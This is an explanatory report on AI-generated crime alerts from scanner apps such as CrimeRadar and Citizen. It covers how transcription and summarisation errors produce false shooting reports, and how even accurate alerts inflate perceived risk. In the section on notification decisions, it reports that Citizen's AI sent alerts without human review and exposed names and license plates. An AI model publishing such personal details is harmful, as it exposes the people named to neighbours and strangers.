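# How automated crime alerts affect perceived risk and the decisions that follow

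## What automated crime alerts are and what fear of crime means

An automated crime alert is a notification about a possible crime that software selects, writes or sends, with or without human review. People usually receive these alerts through a neighborhood-alert app, which shows nearby incidents or residents' safety posts on their phones. Citizen, CrimeRadar, Nextdoor and Ring's Neighbors are American examples. By 2025 some of these apps were using AI to write alerts as well as deliver them. The effects of alerts on readers fall under the study of fear of crime, an older field that grew up around newspapers, television and talk between neighbors. Few researchers have yet studied AI-written alerts directly, so most of the evidence concerns alerts that people wrote, or crime news in general.

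CrimeRadar uses AI to turn dispatch radio into short written alerts. On July 30, 2026, it issued a fairly ordinary one about a man at a convenience store in Greenfield, a small city in western Massachusetts. Hoffman (2026), in *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps*, compared the alert with the police chief's account. The man had allegedly put on a ski mask inside the store and shown a bread knife, and he destroyed property before he left. The alert matched those details but put the incident at 6:32 p.m., three hours before the 911 call came in at 9:32. That is the difference between Eastern and Pacific time, so a clock setting is a more likely cause than a misheard word. Police treated the episode as a mental health incident, and the man went to the hospital.

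Someone reading that alert two streets away knows about the mask and the knife but not about the hospital. The immediate questions are whether the man is still nearby and whether it is safe to walk the dog. A later question is whether Greenfield is more dangerous than the reader had thought. When Citizen arrived in San Francisco, police there advised people not to rely on a third-party app to judge their personal safety. They told KQED, in *New app tracks crime and emergencies near you*, that scanner traffic is only "the tip of the iceberg" because much of the follow-up to a call happens by cellphone or in person.

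### Where alerts come from and who writes them

Dispatch radio is CrimeRadar's main source of information and a large part of Citizen's. It carries much besides crime, and in CrimeRadar's store listing, TownTalk also offers notifications on wildfires and highway accidents. Apps can monitor only the radio traffic that agencies broadcast openly. Police in Longmont, Colorado, encrypt their radio while the fire department does not, a city spokesperson explains in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*. A neighboring town with open police channels could appear to have more crime on the map only because scanner software can pick up its police radio.

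Nextdoor and Neighbors show whatever residents post, including reports of strangers they found suspicious. Sensors can trigger alerts without a witness. *Community Surveillance Apps*, a critical guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that gunshot detections from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that cities install, have triggered alerts on apps like Citizen. In *Can your smartphone detect gunfire?*, Wolf (2026) describes a Chicago startup, SplitSec, that is testing an app to turn Android phones into gunshot sensors.

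Online posts are a trickier source because a post may be a copy of an alert. In April 2026, CrimeRadar's software mistook a person's name on the radio in Orange, Massachusetts, for "shooter at Town Hall." The summary appeared on social media, a dispatcher in neighboring Athol alerted the police chief there, and the Athol chief called the Orange chief to ask about an active shooting. Anyone who saw both the app and the post might have counted one false report as two.

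Alerts differ in who writes them as well as in where their information comes from. In 2019, both people and software monitored the scanners for Citizen (Claims Journal, 2019). *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* (404 Media) reported that by August 2025 the company's AI was writing first notifications and sending them before any employee had looked at them. Staff added context or removed private details afterward. Neighbors write their own posts, and public agencies write some alerts. Under a 2025 partnership between Citizen and the police-technology company Axon, selected agencies can send official notices directly to users in an affected area (Citizen, *Verified Partnerships for Safer Communities*). Citizen alerts can therefore come from different kinds of writers, and a study of Citizen users from around 2020 is mainly evidence about human-written alerts.

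Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell who or what wrote an alert. In December 2026, residents of Delmont, Pennsylvania, received alerts about robberies, assaults and shots fired through Life360, an app for sharing one's location with family. The borough's police chief called the alerts "fictitious" and said it was unclear how or why Life360 was making them, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026). AI may have written them, but no public evidence confirms this.

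### From Vigilante to the AI scanner apps

Citizen began in New York in 2016 as Vigilante, with an early pitch that played on the tension between the community and the police, and took its current name the following year. Its alerts contained mistakes well before AI wrote any of them. Mother Jones recorded an unconfirmed report, from when Citizen covered five metropolitan areas, that one woman had thrown a brain at another, when the object was actually a frame.

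Citizen still grew quickly, passing a million downloads by mid-2019. Two years later it operated in more than 60 cities and had nearly 10 million users, according to GeekWire's *Community safety app Citizen launching in Seattle after attracting 10M users*. New York's city government opened its own account on the app in July 2025. The NYC Mayor's Office put the local audience at over 3 million in *Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications With 'NYC Public Safety' Account* (2025).

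"Users" can mean different things in these figures. AppGoblin's *Citizen*, a rough third-party estimate from mid-2026, gives the iPhone version 25 million installs but only about 1.3 million monthly active users in total. If that estimate is roughly right, the city's 3 million is probably a count of accounts or downloads, many of them dormant. This matters for research on fear because a person who installed the app in 2020 and silenced it has received almost no alerts since.

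The AI scanner apps grew faster and spread to smaller places. The Shib Daily, a minor news site, reported in *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025) that CrimeRadar had over 2 million users by December 2025, with 700,000 downloads in the preceding month. Citizen still lists particular cities where its free alerts work best, while CrimeRadar offers scanner traffic from all 50 states. CrimeRadar's summaries cover towns the size of Orange, where paying someone to listen to the radio all night would make little commercial sense.

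### Perceived risk and fear of crime

Perceived risk is a person's estimate of how likely they are to become a victim, or of how much crime an area has. People can view national and local crime quite differently. In an October 2025 Gallup poll cited by the Athol Daily News, 49 percent of Americans rated crime as extremely or very serious in the country as a whole, and 12 percent said the same of their own area. The usual explanation is that people learn about national crime from the news and about local crime from experience. One version of this idea is cultivation, the hypothesis that long exposure to a medium's recurring picture of the world moves beliefs toward that picture. Neighborhood-alert apps deliver something like crime news about the reader's own streets, so if they change beliefs, the change would most likely appear in how people rate crime in their own area.

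Fear of crime is worry about becoming a victim. It is broader than perceived risk because it includes an emotion and changes in behavior as well as a belief about risk. Chordia, Kim and colleagues (2024) take this division from criminology in *Tuning into the World*, a study of how the design of safety apps affects fear. For a Greenfield resident, the belief might be that a masked man could well turn up at that store again. The emotion is the unease they feel when walking past it, and the behavior is buying milk somewhere else. Each part can change without the others. A person may cross the street out of habit and feel nothing, or feel sick with worry while thinking an attack is quite unlikely. So the survey question "How worried are you?" does not measure perceived risk, and an increase in one does not establish an increase in the other.

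Nor is all fear harmful. Criminologists call fear functional when it prompts precautions that make a person feel safer at no cost to quality of life, such as locking the windows. Dysfunctional fear lowers quality of life, directly or through the precautions it prompts, as when someone gives up public transport or stays in every night. Chordia and colleagues sorted volunteers with a questionnaire that the criminologists Jackson and Gray had developed:

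- People who were "not very" or "not at all" worried about crime counted as unworried.
- People who were "very" or "fairly" worried counted as dysfunctionally worried if either the worry or their precautions reduced their quality of life.
- People who were just as worried counted as functionally worried if their quality of life had not suffered and their precautions made them feel at least "a little" safer.

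The grouping depends entirely on the person's own judgment, so two people with the same three locks on the door can fall into different groups. Jackson and Gray defend this by arguing that individuals are best placed to judge the effects on their own lives. The rules as worded also have no group for someone who worries but lives no worse for it and gets no comfort from the locks.

In a large London survey cited by Chordia and colleagues, Gray and colleagues found that 27 percent of the sample had a dysfunctional fear of crime and only 8 percent had a functional one. The survey covered worry about crime in general, in one city, before these apps existed, so it cannot show what alerts do. It does suggest that we should not assume newly worried people will become sensibly cautious.

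### What it takes to call a belief distorted

Critics often say that the apps distort people's sense of danger. EFF, for example, argues that they can make a community seem less safe than it is. Testing this claim requires comparing how dangerous people think their community is with a measure of how dangerous it actually is. Without that comparison, a study that finds more fear among app users can't show that they overestimate the danger.

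Two of the three usual benchmarks are recorded crime and victimization surveys, and neither is a complete measure of crime. Recorded crime is what police have logged as offenses. It is available for small areas and goes back decades, but it leaves out crimes that victims never reported, and the counts shift when departments change how they classify offenses. Victimization surveys ask a sample of people about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. The main American survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey, interviews people aged 12 and over in a national sample of households. It can't count murders because it relies on interviewing victims. It also leaves out crimes against businesses, such as the wrecked stock in Greenfield, and its sample is far too small to describe a single neighborhood.

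Calls for service are requests for police help, mostly by telephone, which dispatchers log whether or not anyone confirms a crime. They are fast and local, and are closest to what the scanner apps summarize. They also include false alarms, medical crises, multiple calls about the same event, and reports of people who merely looked out of place. An app could therefore reproduce every call accurately and still lead readers to overestimate how much crime there is.

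The choice of benchmark can considerably change how accurate a resident's perceived risk seems. In a hypothetical town of 8,000 homes, a resident believes, after months of alerts, that any given home has a 1 in 10 chance of being burgled this year. Police record 40 burglaries, each at a different home, surveys suggest that victims report only half of burglaries, and dispatchers log 120 calls about suspected break-ins.

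| Benchmark | Count in a year | Chance per home | Size of the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crime | 40 | 1 in 200 | 20 times |
| Recorded crime, adjusted for unreported burglaries | 80 | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| Calls for service | 120 | 1 in 67 | about 7 times |

The resident is wrong on every row, but by different amounts. The adjusted figure is the best of the three for estimating a person's chance of becoming a victim. Calls for service are better for checking whether a particular alert matches any event, and police chiefs already use them that way. After CrimeRadar reported a possible shooting in Orange on May 11, 2026, the chief searched his department's calls and found nothing that fit. In Delmont, "fictitious" likewise meant that the alerts matched no incident reported to or handled by the borough's police. This check would not confirm an alert about a real crime that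 nobody reported, but a run of robberies and gunfire in a small borough is unlikely to go unreported.

People need crime statistics to judge whether crime is rising, just as they do to judge how common it is. The number of alerts can grow because an agency joins the app or the software takes in another radio channel, even if crime hasn't changed. At the launch of New York City's Citizen account, the mayor said that the first six months of 2025 had the fewest shootings and homicides in the city's recorded history (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications*, 2025). A politician's remark is no substitute for the statistics, but killings are the crime least likely to go unrecorded. By his account, shootings were falling, so a New Yorker who took an increase in alerts to mean they were rising would have been wrong.

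Fear can also rise when a person's estimate of risk is correct. Suppose another resident of the invented town thought the chance of a burglary was 1 in 1,000, then read a true alert about someone trying back doors on her street. If she now puts the chance at 1 in 100, her perceived risk has risen tenfold, and her new estimate is correct. The alert was also relevant, because it concerned her street and a door she could lock. Her fear is functional if she locks the door and sleeps better. If she instead stops going out in the evening and feels no safer at home, it is dysfunctional, even though her estimate is correct.

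## How an alert is produced and where errors enter

A radio-based alert system records a transmission, turns the speech into text, writes a summary with a crime label, matches the location to a map and decides whether to notify anyone. Staff may edit the alert later. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the later steps usually pass it on.

Citizen and CrimeRadar describe their systems only in outline, but a fuller public account exists for a traffic system that works in much the same way. In *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*, Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built at Purdue University to find crashes and fires along 71 miles of Interstate 65 in Indiana. It emails traffic managers instead of alerting the public, and it picks out incidents with keyword rules, whereas CrimeRadar uses generative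 AI. Its early steps are similar to those of the crime alert systems, though. Its emails arrived an average of 59 seconds after the radio message.

### Capturing the radio

Purdue's scanners monitored police, fire and ambulance channels in four counties. Recording started when someone transmitted on one of them and stopped when the signal dropped, so each file held a single exchange, usually 3 to 10 seconds long. The software stored the time, agency and channel with the audio. An alert depends on those details, because an officer talking to a local dispatcher has little reason to name the town. If the details are wrong, the alert will be wrong even if the transcript is accurate. The three-hour error in CrimeRadar's otherwise accurate Greenfield alert probably came from the timestamp.

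Some of the audio comes from volunteers. One of them, who posts on a scanner hobbyists' forum as Enforcer52, streams emergency radio from Lake Livingston, Texas. In *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, the volunteer describes following the CrimeRadar alerts based on those feeds, finding that they regularly garbled the calls, and suspecting that the Texas accent was the cause. This is one person's impression, but it shows that an app may have little control over the quality of the recordings it uses.

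The typical error at the capture stage is a mix-up between places or channels. Older VHF radio signals travel a long way, and Gartner and colleagues warn that one county's traffic can "appear as another's." On December 9, 2025, CrimeRadar sent an alert about the shooting of a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 a.m., but no such shooting had happened. Police said the app had transcribed dispatches from other jurisdictions, according to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). The alert named Randolph County (north of Columbia), Jackson County (around Kansas City) and Perry County (in the southeast of the state). It also cited a "Genevieve County," which does not exist, although Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County, as KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* points out. Stray radio signals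 are an unlikely explanation because the counties are so far apart. The software may have combined several feeds or matched a place name to the wrong town, but the police account doesn't establish which.

Merging channels within one city can also cause errors. In July 2026, an AI-generated alert in Waco, Texas, reported that a police officer had been shot. The source was a training exercise, and the app had merged traffic from a back channel with the main channel, according to *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026). Software could transcribe every word of such an exercise correctly and still produce a false alert, because the participants may mention that it is an exercise only once, or on a different channel.

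### Turning speech into text

Police radio is harder for software to transcribe than most speech because transmissions are short and noisy, and officers use codes and call signs that rarely occur elsewhere. Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

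*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) provides an early benchmark based on human transcripts of 62,080 Chicago police transmissions, about 46 hours of audio. The best off-the-shelf model tested had a word error rate of 47.5 percent, and OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a rate of 50.8 percent. An earlier version of Whisper had a rate of 2.7 percent on clean audiobook recordings. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, lowered one model's error rate to 27.3 percent.

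People disagreed with one another at about the same rate. When the researchers scored one person's transcript against another's, the median word error rate was 25.9 percent for professional transcribers and 28.9 percent for the others. This does not establish that the fine-tuned model was as good as a person, because two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong, and some of the differences were just spelling. On the other hand, the transcribers could hear the surrounding conversation, while the models received one transmission at a time.

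Human transcribers could also mark a passage as unintelligible, and they did so in about 13 percent of the transmissions. The off-the-shelf models lacked this option. Whisper had no such marker in its vocabulary, so it could only produce some words for the passage or leave them out.

Many of the errors were in numbers. Whisper's most common confusions included "two" with "twenty" and "three" with "thirty." Officers use numbers for street addresses, ages and call signs, so these errors can make the most important details in a local alert wrong.

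Newer results are better, but by less than they first appear. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 and a newer model, Qwen3-ASR, on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. Used off the shelf, the models had word error rates of 34 to 44 percent. Whisper's rate in Chicago was 44 percent, down from 51 percent for the same model in 2024, but the later study used a smaller sample and counted "ten four" and "10-4" as the same words. Before the researchers standardized the text, Whisper's rate there was 73 percent. Under the same rules, Qwen3-ASR did better than Whisper in Chicago, at 34 percent, but the two were almost level in Baltimore.

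The researchers then tried to improve the models without paying people to transcribe more radio. Each model transcribed about 24 hours of audio from each city, a separate language model filtered out transcripts that seemed implausible for police radio, and the researchers trained the speech model on the rest. Qwen3-ASR's error rate fell from 34.4 to 30.5 percent in Chicago, but only from 36.1 to 35.0 percent in Baltimore. Human transcripts from the same city would probably help more, but collecting them everywhere would be expensive. When the researchers trained Whisper on human transcripts from Baltimore, it got worse on Chicago radio. The developers of an app that covers all 50 states therefore can't assume that training on a few big cities will fix its transcripts in small towns.

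An app could also hold back transcripts in which the speech model has low confidence, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. In Indiana, Gartner and colleagues found that confidence scores, combined with message length, helped separate real dispatches from static. Chaparala and colleagues found that the models' own scores were largely ineffective at the harder task of separating good transcripts from bad ones. A typical cutoff removed less than two of the 24 hours of audio. Many of the bad transcripts were fluent English. In Chicago, an off-the-shelf model transcribed "935" as "nice to meet you," and in Baltimore "Charlie 22" became "are they playing too."

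The language model did better because it could discard sentences like these, which officers are unlikely to say on the radio. It would help much less with an error such as "shooter at Town Hall," which a police dispatcher might say. When the researchers repeated the process in the Baltimore experiment, the filter kept more transcripts in each round, but the error rate among them rose from 33 to 37 percent. The researchers suggest that the training may have made the transcripts look more like police radio without making them more accurate.

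### Writing the summary and the crime label

Summarizing turns fragments of radio talk into a readable account of an event. It typically goes wrong by building a crime around a misheard phrase or losing the context that made the phrase harmless. Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* describes a case from Bend, Oregon, where an officer was at "Shop with a Cop," a holiday event where police take children to buy toys. CrimeRadar turned this into "shot with a cop," which suggested that someone had shot an officer.

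The recording was murky, but a listener could make out the correct words, according to the Athol Daily News. The radio had also carried a "man down alarm." If the software combined the alarm with the unclear words, the alarm may have made a shooting seem more likely. Context usually helps to resolve an unclear word, but here it could have led to the wrong interpretation. A person from Bend would probably have recognized the name of the event.

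Another CrimeRadar alert reported a shooting at a school with about 320 students, and the school district activated its emergency plans. The company later explained that its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at," as Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids* reports. Officers routinely use the original phrase to tell a dispatcher where they have stopped. In Orange, the software likewise turned a person's name into "shooter" when the chief had only wanted a cruiser to check whether someone was at Town Hall.

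404 Media reported that Citizen's AI made a similar error when it turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident." An editor would have caught that one without listening to the recording, since the phrase makes no sense. A mistaken "shooting at" followed by the name of a school is harder to catch, because an editor would have to play the audio or call the police.

A correct transcript can still lead to the wrong label. A dispatcher may pass on a caller's report of gunfire that turns out to be fireworks, so the summary has to show that the report is unconfirmed. CrimeRadar's May 2026 alert about Orange did this by describing the shooting as only possible, giving a crisis hotline as the source, and adding that officers were trying to find out more. The alert matched no call in the police records, and its cause remains unknown, so it cannot be attributed to an error at any one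 step.

### Matching the location

The software then has to turn spoken directions into a point on a map. In the Purdue study, the keyword rules flagged 87 transmissions over about seven weeks. The software placed 37 by their mile markers. The researchers placed another 40 by hand and could not locate the remaining 10. Most of the transmissions that needed manual placement were about incidents near the interstate rather than on it.

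CrimeRadar checks addresses automatically, a spokesperson told the Athol Daily News. The check should catch a street that does not exist, but it may miss a wrong address that does exist. Suppose an officer says "2 Main Street" and the software transcribes it as "20 Main Street," a kind of error that was common in Chicago. If both addresses exist, the alert will pass the check and put the incident at the wrong building. A Main Street in the wrong town would also pass, unless the check took into account which agency was speaking.

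Even a correct location may go out of date. In the Purdue system's best example, a truck fire on June 27, 2025, the system transcribed the first dispatch almost perfectly. The message gave a mile marker, but the truck was still moving. Ten minutes later, the dispatcher had the driver on the phone and reported that he had stopped near an overpass. An alert sent after the first message can't include what the dispatcher learns later.

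### Deciding whether to notify

Purdue's rule for sending an email required the transcript to contain a reference to the interstate and a word or code for an incident, such as "crash" or "fire," but not a location. The rule flagged 87 of more than 100,000 recorded transmissions, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. The researchers have not yet measured how many real incidents it missed. A rule that is too strict will miss important events, but loosening it too much will send people alerts about things that hardly concern them. Enforcer52, for example, complained that CrimeRadar was issuing alerts about leg pain and nosebleeds.

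CrimeRadar says that it screens posts further with AI and has a person review particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. A company spokesperson said that the alert about a shooter at Orange Town Hall did not meet the company's criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents. Few reports seem to have higher stakes than one of a gunman in a public building, so either the criteria were too narrow or the software did not detect that the report met them.

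Citizen's staff handled this step until its AI began sending first notifications without review. The change came in stages, and Tangermann quotes a company insider who described "the next iteration" as AI sending out incidents from radio clips by itself. One of 404 Media's three sources explained the change by saying, "Speed was the name of the game." The company had recently laid off more than a dozen unionized employees, and some of the sources linked the layoffs to AI and to moving work overseas.

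An editor who reviews alerts after they are sent can listen to later clips and add that nobody was hurt, but some users will already have read the first version. Citizen's AI also published names and license plates, which an alert can expose even when every word is correct. Checking alerts before sending them would avoid this but delay them. With a system as fast as Purdue's, an editor who spent a minute on each alert would roughly double the time before it arrived.

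404 Media's reporting gives examples of AI errors but no error rate, and staff-written alerts had errors too, so this evidence doesn't show that Citizen's AI makes more mistakes than its staff did. However, the change removed a chance to catch obvious mistakes before anyone read them.

When an error in a published alert goes uncorrected, the usual reason is that nobody asked for a correction. CrimeRadar corrected the false school alert after users flagged it, but it received no feedback on the accuracy of the Orange alert. A false report can therefore stay up because the people who read it believed it or never learned that it was wrong.

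### Why word error rate does not give the share of false alerts

The studies of police radio measured errors in transcripts, not in the alerts sent to people's phones, so a word error rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of all alerts are false. The studies also tested models that anyone can download, while Citizen and CrimeRadar may use different or better ones.

Word error rate gives every word equal weight, but a few words determine whether an alert is true. If an officer says, "Show me at the Shop with a Cop event in Redmond," and the software changes only "Shop" to "shot," it gets one word out of eleven wrong, for an error rate of 9 percent. That would be an excellent score for police radio, but the resulting alert could be badly wrong. When the software turned "935" into "nice to meet you," the error rate was above 100 percent, but no reasonable system would send an alert about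 it.

Errors are also concentrated in messages that are unlikely to lead to alerts. Gartner and colleagues compared software transcripts of 2,907 recordings with human transcripts. One version of Whisper had an average word error rate of 72 percent across all the recordings, but 33 percent on messages of more than 20 words. Short messages are often acknowledgments such as "10-4." A long dispatch is more likely to describe an incident, and it may repeat the important details, so a detail that the software gets wrong once may be transcribed correctly the next time.

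The steps after transcription can also raise or lower the number of false alerts. A summary may leave out a garbled phrase that adds nothing, or it may describe a training exercise as a shooting even though the transcript was accurate. Two apps with the same word error rate could therefore have very different shares of false alerts.

### How many alerts could be false

The share of false alerts also depends on the base rate, which is how common an event is among all the signals processed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app processes 100,000 transmissions and 1 in 1,000 concerns a shooting. The software correctly labels 95 percent of those 100 transmissions and wrongly labels 0.2 percent of the other 99,900 as shootings. It would then produce 95 correct shooting alerts and about 200 false ones, so about two-thirds of its shooting alerts would be false.

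In a hypothetical set of 100,000 transmissions, 100 are about shootings, and the software labels 95 of them correctly. It also mislabels about 200 of the other 99,900 as shootings. If each shooting label produces one alert, users receive about 295 shooting alerts. Only 95 of those, or about 32 percent, are true, even though the software labeled 99.8 percent of all transmissions correctly.

In general, if *p* is the share of transmissions that concern a shooting, *c* is the share of those that the software catches, and *m* is the share of the others that it mislabels, then

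$$\text{share of shooting alerts that are true} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)m}$$

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| Software catches every shooting | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Software mislabels 0.02% of the rest | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| Only 1 in 10,000 transmissions concerns a shooting | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

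Mislabeling fewer ordinary transmissions helps a great deal, because they far outnumber reports of shootings and produce nearly all the false alerts. Catching more shootings barely helps. The last row describes a safer place that uses the same software, where about 19 out of 20 shooting alerts are false. Scanner apps therefore call for particular caution in small towns, where shootings are rare but officers still tell dispatchers all day to show them out at an address.

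The example simplifies how an app would work. A real shooting usually produces many transmissions, so software could wait for a second one before sending an alert. This would delay alerts but filter out some mishearings. Others would remain, because an officer may repeat a name that the software gets wrong both times. The example also counts an alert as true if the transmission was about a reported shooting, even if the caller had heard a car backfire, so the share of alerts about confirmed shootings would be even lower.

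No public audit gives the error rate for CrimeRadar, Citizen or any similar app, and it can't be worked out from press reports. Reporters learned of the false alerts in Bend, Columbia, Orange and Waco because the alerts alarmed people and police objected. An accurate alert about a shoplifter seldom makes the news, and the Greenfield one did only because Hoffman was already writing about the apps. Nobody has published the total number of alerts sent, either. If CrimeRadar sent a million alerts in a year, a few dozen known errors could mean that its error rate was very low, or that it was high and most errors went unnoticed.

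The Life360 alerts in Delmont are even harder to use as evidence, because WPXI reported that police there did not know what was producing them. The cause could be a speech error, a wrong location or something unrelated to radio or AI. Until the cause is known, these alerts should not count as AI errors.

Outside researchers could audit an app's alerts where police radio is open. They could save the alerts as they appeared, draw a random sample, and compare each one with the recording and the police department's calls for service. CrimeRadar displays incidents for only two weeks, so the alerts would have to be saved promptly. Broadcastify, the public website from which Srivastava and colleagues took their Chicago recordings, keeps audio for six months. To find out what the app missed, the researchers would also need to start from the calls and look for matching alerts. User complaints wouldn't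 reveal these errors, because if software turned "shooting at" into "show me out at," users would receive no alert.

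## Why accurate alerts can still raise perceived risk

An app whose alerts were all accurate could still lead users to overestimate their own risk, because the alerts would cover only the worst moments of local life and users would have to guess at the rest. This can happen whether a person or software writes the alerts. Most of the relevant research concerns television drama and news, and none of it tested AI-written alerts.

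### What the apps show and leave out

In 2020, Citizen's staff filtered out a large share of the incidents reported to 911. According to the news site Prism, they gave priority to incidents that were still in progress or could reasonably endanger the public. They left out minor crimes, medical incidents, traffic stops, arguments without weapons and reports of suspicious people. Users heard about shootings, robberies, fires, gas leaks, missing people and heavy police activity. In its help text, which Comparably's *Citizen FAQs* reproduces, the company explained only that trained analysts applied "a set of complex criteria." Those rules date from when people chose the incidents, and the AI that now writes first notifications may not follow them exactly.

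Citizen's feed is more alarming than the calls behind it because the app picks out the dangerous incidents. Someone who reads ten alerts learns about ten of the worst things that happened nearby and nothing about the calls that police settled in five minutes. The selection rules still make sense for an emergency app, and leaving out "suspicious person" reports spares users a lot of guesswork about strangers.

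Users often don't learn how an incident ended, either. Nextgov's *An App For Mapping Crime, or Urban Paranoia?* (2019) describes a Wednesday afternoon alert in East Baltimore about a worker threatening to burn down a building. By Thursday evening, the alert was still on the map and Citizen had posted no update. The reporter also saw three-day-old incidents glowing beside others from the past hour. Citizen said the map showed roughly the last 15 incidents in a service area. Such a map looks equally busy whether those incidents happened over an afternoon or a week.

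A privacy rule can make an incident seem more threatening to strangers than it was. In 2019, Citizen's policy was to place domestic abuse incidents at the nearest intersection instead of the home address. A user who sees "woman assaulted" at a street corner may well picture an attack on a passerby. When Nextgov asked about a domestic abuse alert that did show an address, a spokesperson said the first call had come in as an assault and added, "Once we learned it was domestic in nature, we stopped providing additional details." Withholding those details protected the victim, but neighbors never learned that the attacker was probably no danger to them.

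Apps that rely on residents' posts have a similar slant. Chordia and colleagues cite Kennedy and Coelho's finding that reports on platforms like Nextdoor are overwhelmingly about strangers committing offenses near people's homes. Residents rarely post that their street was quiet. Citizen might not publish such a post anyway, because its *Reporting Guidelines* say moderators may reject a user's video if it lacks evidence of a crime or safety issue.

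### How the radius sets the number of alerts

Most alerts a user receives are about other people, and the number of alerts depends on the radius the app covers. In an invented city with 28,000 residents per square mile, close to New York's density, there are 5 serious incidents a year for every 1,000 residents. Each incident has one victim, who lives nearby, and triggers one accurate alert. A circle with a one-mile radius covers 3.14 square miles and contains about 88,000 people, so a user who asks for alerts within a mile gets about 440 a year. Doubling the radius quadruples the area and raises the total to about 1,760. The average resident's annual risk is 1 in 200 in both cases.

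An invented suburb has the same risk but a tenth of the density, so its residents get a tenth of the alerts. The table also shows the estimated number of days a year without an alert, assuming incidents happen independently and at a steady rate.

| Place and radius | Residents in the circle | Alerts a year | Days with no alert | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, quarter of a mile | 5,500 | 27 | 339 | 1 in 200 |
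| City, one mile | 88,000 | 440 | 109 | 1 in 200 |
| City, two miles | 352,000 | 1,760 | 3 | 1 in 200 |
| Suburb, one mile | 8,800 | 44 | 324 | 1 in 200 |
| Suburb, two miles | 35,200 | 176 | 225 | 1 in 200 |

A city resident who sets a two-mile alert radius would get at least one alert about a serious incident nearly every day. A neighbor in the same building who sets a quarter-mile radius would get one about every two weeks, even though both face the same danger.

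In general, the number of alerts a year is

$$A = \pi R^2 \times D \times r \times s$$

where *R* is the radius in miles, *D* is the number of residents per square mile, *r* is the number of serious incidents per resident per year, and *s* is the share of those incidents that the app reports. Only *r* describes the danger. A user can raise *A* by widening the radius, and a company can raise it by loosening its selection rules.

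For the most serious incidents, the alert radius may cover a whole city. In 2019, Citizen told Nextgov that it sent an average of 74 "major incident" notifications a day across New York, San Francisco and Baltimore, each to every user in the affected city. That averages about 25 a day per city, although New York probably had more. The incidents ranged from manhole fires to attempted stabbings.

### What a careful reader can infer from the count

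To turn a count of alerts into a risk, a reader has to divide by the number of people the alerts could have been about. Hardly anyone knows how many people live within a mile of them. If our city resident thinks her neighborhood has about 5,000 people, 440 incidents a year would suggest a risk of about 1 in 11. Dividing by the correct figure of 88,000 gives 1 in 200.

The count is still informative. Suppose that before installing the app she had assumed there were about 20 serious incidents a year within a mile, a risk of 1 in 4,400. The alerts should raise her estimate to 1 in 200, and she would be right to feel that the area was more dangerous than she had thought. Jazmine Raveneau, a Citizen user who grew up in the South Bronx, told Prism that she felt safer before she had the app, because she now knows about things she doesn't witness herself. We can't tell from her account alone whether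 she overreacted to the alerts or had underestimated the danger before.

A reader who knows roughly how many incidents to expect should barely change her estimate of the risk when the next alert arrives. In a place with 440 incidents a year, she should already expect another one today. She would be wrong to treat each alert as new evidence that crime is getting worse.

A rising count is weak evidence too, unless the rise is large. Chance alone would typically move the city's yearly total by about 21 in either direction, so an increase from 440 to 460 means very little. In the suburb, the typical swing is about 7, so an increase of a fifth, from 44 to 53, could easily be chance. Real incidents often cluster, which makes the swings larger.

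The average of 1 in 200 also hides differences between streets and between people. A small radius is more useful for comparing streets, because 80 incidents would be well above the city average of 27 for a circle that size. But a few blocks full of bars can have many incidents and few residents, and most of the victims may be visitors. Someone who lives there and goes to bed at ten may be at no more risk than anyone else.

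One accurate alert about a robbery two minutes ago is more useful than a year's crime total for deciding whether to walk down a particular street right now. Ben Jealous, an investor in Citizen, told Nextgov about a friend who took another route after seeing a robbery reported at the bank.

### Why examples outweigh the arithmetic

People often estimate risk with the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They seldom divide incidents by residents. In a classic 1973 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the letter K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. It is more often the third, but most people chose the first because words that begin with K are much easier to think of.

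Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason. Alerts are easy to recall because they are recent, concern streets the reader can picture, and arrive while the reader is doing something else. One event can also produce several alerts. By its own count, Citizen posted 15 updates and sent 5 safety notifications to people within three miles during a 2019 shooting at San Francisco State University, before the university acknowledged the incident. The updates were probably useful that night. Months later, they may make the shooting easier for a user to remember, even though it was a single event. The user has no similar memories of the days when nothing happened.

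The best evidence that availability matters for media effects comes from research on television. In a chapter of *Media Effects* (edited by Bryant and Zillmann, 2002), Gerbner and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist L. J. Shrum. Heavy viewers gave answers closer to the world shown on television than light viewers did, and they answered faster, which suggests that their answers were easier to recall. Shrum argued that people making such judgments don't consider where their examples came from.

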